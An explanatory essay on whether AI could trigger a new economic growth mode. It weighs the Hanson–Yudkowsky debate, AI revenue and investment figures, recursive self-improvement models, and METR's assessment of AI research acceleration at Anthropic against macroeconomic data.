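Growth models treat the economy as a whole, so they reveal little about who would benefit first. Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. The mathematician I. J. Good had already described the underlying idea in 1966, when he wrote that an ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite him in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

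Yudkowsky thought this could happen inside a single project. An AI that understood its own design could improve it, use its greater ability to find more improvements, and become far more capable than all of humanity within weeks or even hours. He pointed to human evolution, in which modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that could build cities and reach the moon. A few insights into the design of minds might have an equally large effect.

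Hanson, who thinks most innovations are small, replied that no group produces more than a small part of the knowledge it uses. A project that made a breakthrough would still buy chips, tools and data from others, while rivals copied its methods. One of his examples was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built better tools for thinking and used them to build even better ones. The team invented the mouse but didn't leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools didn't change the inventors' brains, whereas an AI would be improving the inventor itself.

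Past jumps give some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. British inventors could not keep industrial methods to themselves, and other countries adopted them within decades. But European foragers rarely took up farming from their neighbours, and farmers largely replaced them. The later history of AI also partly supports both views. Several companies have produced systems of similar ability within months of one another, as Hanson would expect. But those systems acquired their knowledge through general learning methods, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view than to Hanson's. Hanson had seen promise in Cyc, a database of millions of common-sense facts, mostly entered by hand.

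A speed-up could also begin in one company and then spread. In Forethought's scenario, software improves very quickly inside a laboratory while chips, factories and most other work change at their usual pace, so world output would hardly change at first.

A project's lead over its rivals matters more when growth is faster. If the leading project is three months ahead and capacity doubles every 20 years, it has less than 1 percent more capacity than its rivals. If capacity doubles every month, it has eight times as much. Hanson could therefore be right that methods spread quickly and still underestimate how far ahead a leader would get, especially if growth became as fast as he expects.

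## How a new jump would first show, and whether AI shows it yet

If a new growth mode starts as a small, fast-growing sector inside the old economy, as Hanson suggested, it will be hard to see at first in the growth rate of the whole economy. In his example of a jump that becomes noticeable in 2041, the growth rate in 2040 has risen by less than 0.4 percent of its old value. No statistical office could detect such a small change.

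### A sector that doubles every year

Suppose a sector makes up 1 percent of an economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent. Growth in the first year is

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97 percent

so the sector adds about one percentage point. If nothing slows it, its share and its effect then rise quickly:

| Years from the start | Sector's share of output, % | Growth of the whole economy over the next year, % |
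|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 13 | 15 |
| 6 | 35 | 37 |
| 7 | 51 | 53 |

The sector reaches half of output in about seven years. If it had started at 0.1 percent of output, it would have taken three and a half years longer. In the first year it would have added only a tenth of a percentage point to growth, which is less than the usual revisions to growth figures.

Almost every fast sector leaves this path early. It runs out of eager customers. Its costs also rise, because it competes for workers, materials and savings that grow only as fast as the old economy. British railway building grew to about 6 or 7 percent of national income in 1847 and then collapsed. Railway traffic kept growing for decades, but the British economy never grew at the pace of the railway boom.

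To escape these limits, a sector that started a new growth mode would have to produce more of its own inputs and raise its customers' incomes fast enough for them to keep buying. Fast growth is common in sectors with a tiny share of output, so it is weak evidence of a new mode. Stronger evidence would be a growth rate that does not fall as the sector's share rises from 1 percent to 3 and then 10.

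### How large AI is now

In August 2026 Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. In September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion. Annualised revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year, and neither figure is audited. Together they come to about 0.11 percent of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. Other companies sell AI too, but three times the two companies' combined revenue would still be only about a third of 1 percent of world output.

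Frontier AI revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* In the first months of 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate. The doubling times for these periods are about seven, five and a half, and four months, respectively. Hanson assumes that a new sector already grows at about the rate the whole economy will reach later, so if AI were such a sector, the world economy would eventually double every few months. But a sector this small can grow for years just by finding its first customers, and Todd thought it was too early to say whether an acceleration had begun.

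Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what AI produces. If a lawyer pays $20 for help that saves $200 of work, most of the gain appears in the law firm's accounts or in lower prices for its clients. But AI companies pay much of their revenue to data centre owners, so they add less value than their sales suggest. Some of those sales are also for work that people used to do, and add little to total output.

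Investment is much larger than revenue. According to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware reported in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up from $410 billion in 2025. The 2026 total is about 0.6 percent of world output, and most of it is for AI. But this spending doesn't measure what AI produces, because a new data centre counts towards output while people are building it, even if its computers later sit idle.

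The increase of $315 billion equals about 1 percent of American output. It adds less than that to American growth, because some of the data centres are abroad and many of the chips come from Taiwan. Still, a building boom of this size can raise growth for a few years without a new growth mode, as railway building did.

Economic growth shows no jump so far. World output grew by a little over 3 percent in 2025, and in early 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast about the same growth for 2026. American output grew by about 2 percent in 2025. Output per hour of work also grew by about 2 percent, close to its average rate since the late 1940s. These figures are weak evidence against a jump because AI revenue is only 0.11 percent of world output. It could double in a year and add only about a tenth of a percentage point to world growth.

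Hanson still saw no break in May 2025. He noted that five more years of jobs data had hardly changed his earlier finding that automation was not speeding up. Most of the growth in AI revenue came after that, and average ratings of how automated jobs are would probably not reflect a sector as small as AI.

### How strong the feedback has to be

AI would have a better chance of escaping the usual limits if it sped up its own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong that feedback would have to be for the acceleration to be self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in the number of researchers or in computing power.

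In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

Each term is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent.

They measure this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. Each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, so the loop was about three-fifths as strong as it needed to be. They think it has been getting stronger.

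The 9 percent comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and such reports are unreliable. Workers surveyed by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, typically said that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Experiments have found much smaller effects. METR (2026) found that open-source developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools in early 2025. Some of the same developers took about 18 percent less time in a later round, although the uncertainty range included no effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

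Anthropic's own figures are higher. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, though the company said this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March staff survey, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive. METR considers those informal polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

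### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the threshold is met only if the company observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

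On 10 November 2026, Anthropic reported in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Anthropic has not published enough evidence for others to check the filing's claim.

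METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, with access to internal data and unreleased models. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. The METR staff were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

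METR's researchers are independent of Anthropic, but their data came from the company. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of their conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

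The size of the acceleration also depends on the comparison. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's caveats that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check.

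A doubling of pace here means twice as many index points per year. If the pace doubled once and then stayed there, that would be a step of the kind Hanson describes, but much smaller. A self-sustaining loop would make the pace keep rising. We can't tell which is happening from one year of faster progress, which is why forecasts based on it differ so much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

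### The argument that the pace is not rising

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post from September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects very rapid progress. But he doubts that this feedback will sustain itself, because he estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so. Cunningham and colleagues, in an estimate published the same month, found that less than a doubling would be enough. The gap between the two estimates shows how little anyone knows about the strength of the feedback.

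Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. Each gain in ability should speed up research by less than the one before, and faster progress would require exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was speeding up, even as AI became much more capable. The article also describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who do find an acceleration, but with each unit of progress becoming more expensive.

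Naam wrote before METR published its assessment, which included models that the public had not seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that the public models alone could show a single step up with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks this reading no longer works once the unreleased models are included. METR's results weaken Naam's claim that the rate has not risen. They weaken his claim about diminishing returns less, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress for a time.

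Cunningham and colleagues describe how such a spurt could end. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency. Progress then depends on parts of the work that AI improves less. They also warn that AI might get much better at improving algorithms without improving as much at work that matters to the rest of the economy. One reason this could happen, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, is that companies can generate unlimited practice problems in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but not in most other work. Test scores could then accelerate for years while world output grew at its usual pace.

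### What to watch for

AI would have to meet several criteria before it counted as the start of a new growth mode. For comparison, world output grew by 4.9 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, its best long period. American output per hour grew by about 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, as computers and the Internet spread, and then its growth slowed again.

| Observation | Evidence for a jump | Evidence against |
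|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | Still doubles every year or faster after passing 1 percent and then 3 percent of world output | Slows to ordinary growth while below about 1 percent |
| American output per hour | Grows by more than 4 percent a year for several years, including in industries that don't build or supply data centres | Stays near 2 percent, or reaches 3 percent and falls back |
| World output | Grows by more than 5 percent a year for several years and is still speeding up | Stays near 3 percent, or speeds up only while companies are building data centres |
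| AI progress | Keeps accelerating even when computing power and research staff do not grow faster | Accelerates only on tasks that are easy to check, or only when companies spend more |

Deliberate delays could make the last of these harder to interpret. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Nobody outside the company can verify these dates. Slower progress after such a delay would not show that the feedback was weak.

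Revenue is easier to check, especially now that Anthropic is a listed company, but we will have to wait for an answer. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI will reach 1 percent of world output around the beginning of 2030 if it doubles every year, or in early 2028 if it keeps growing as fast as frontier AI revenue did in 2025.
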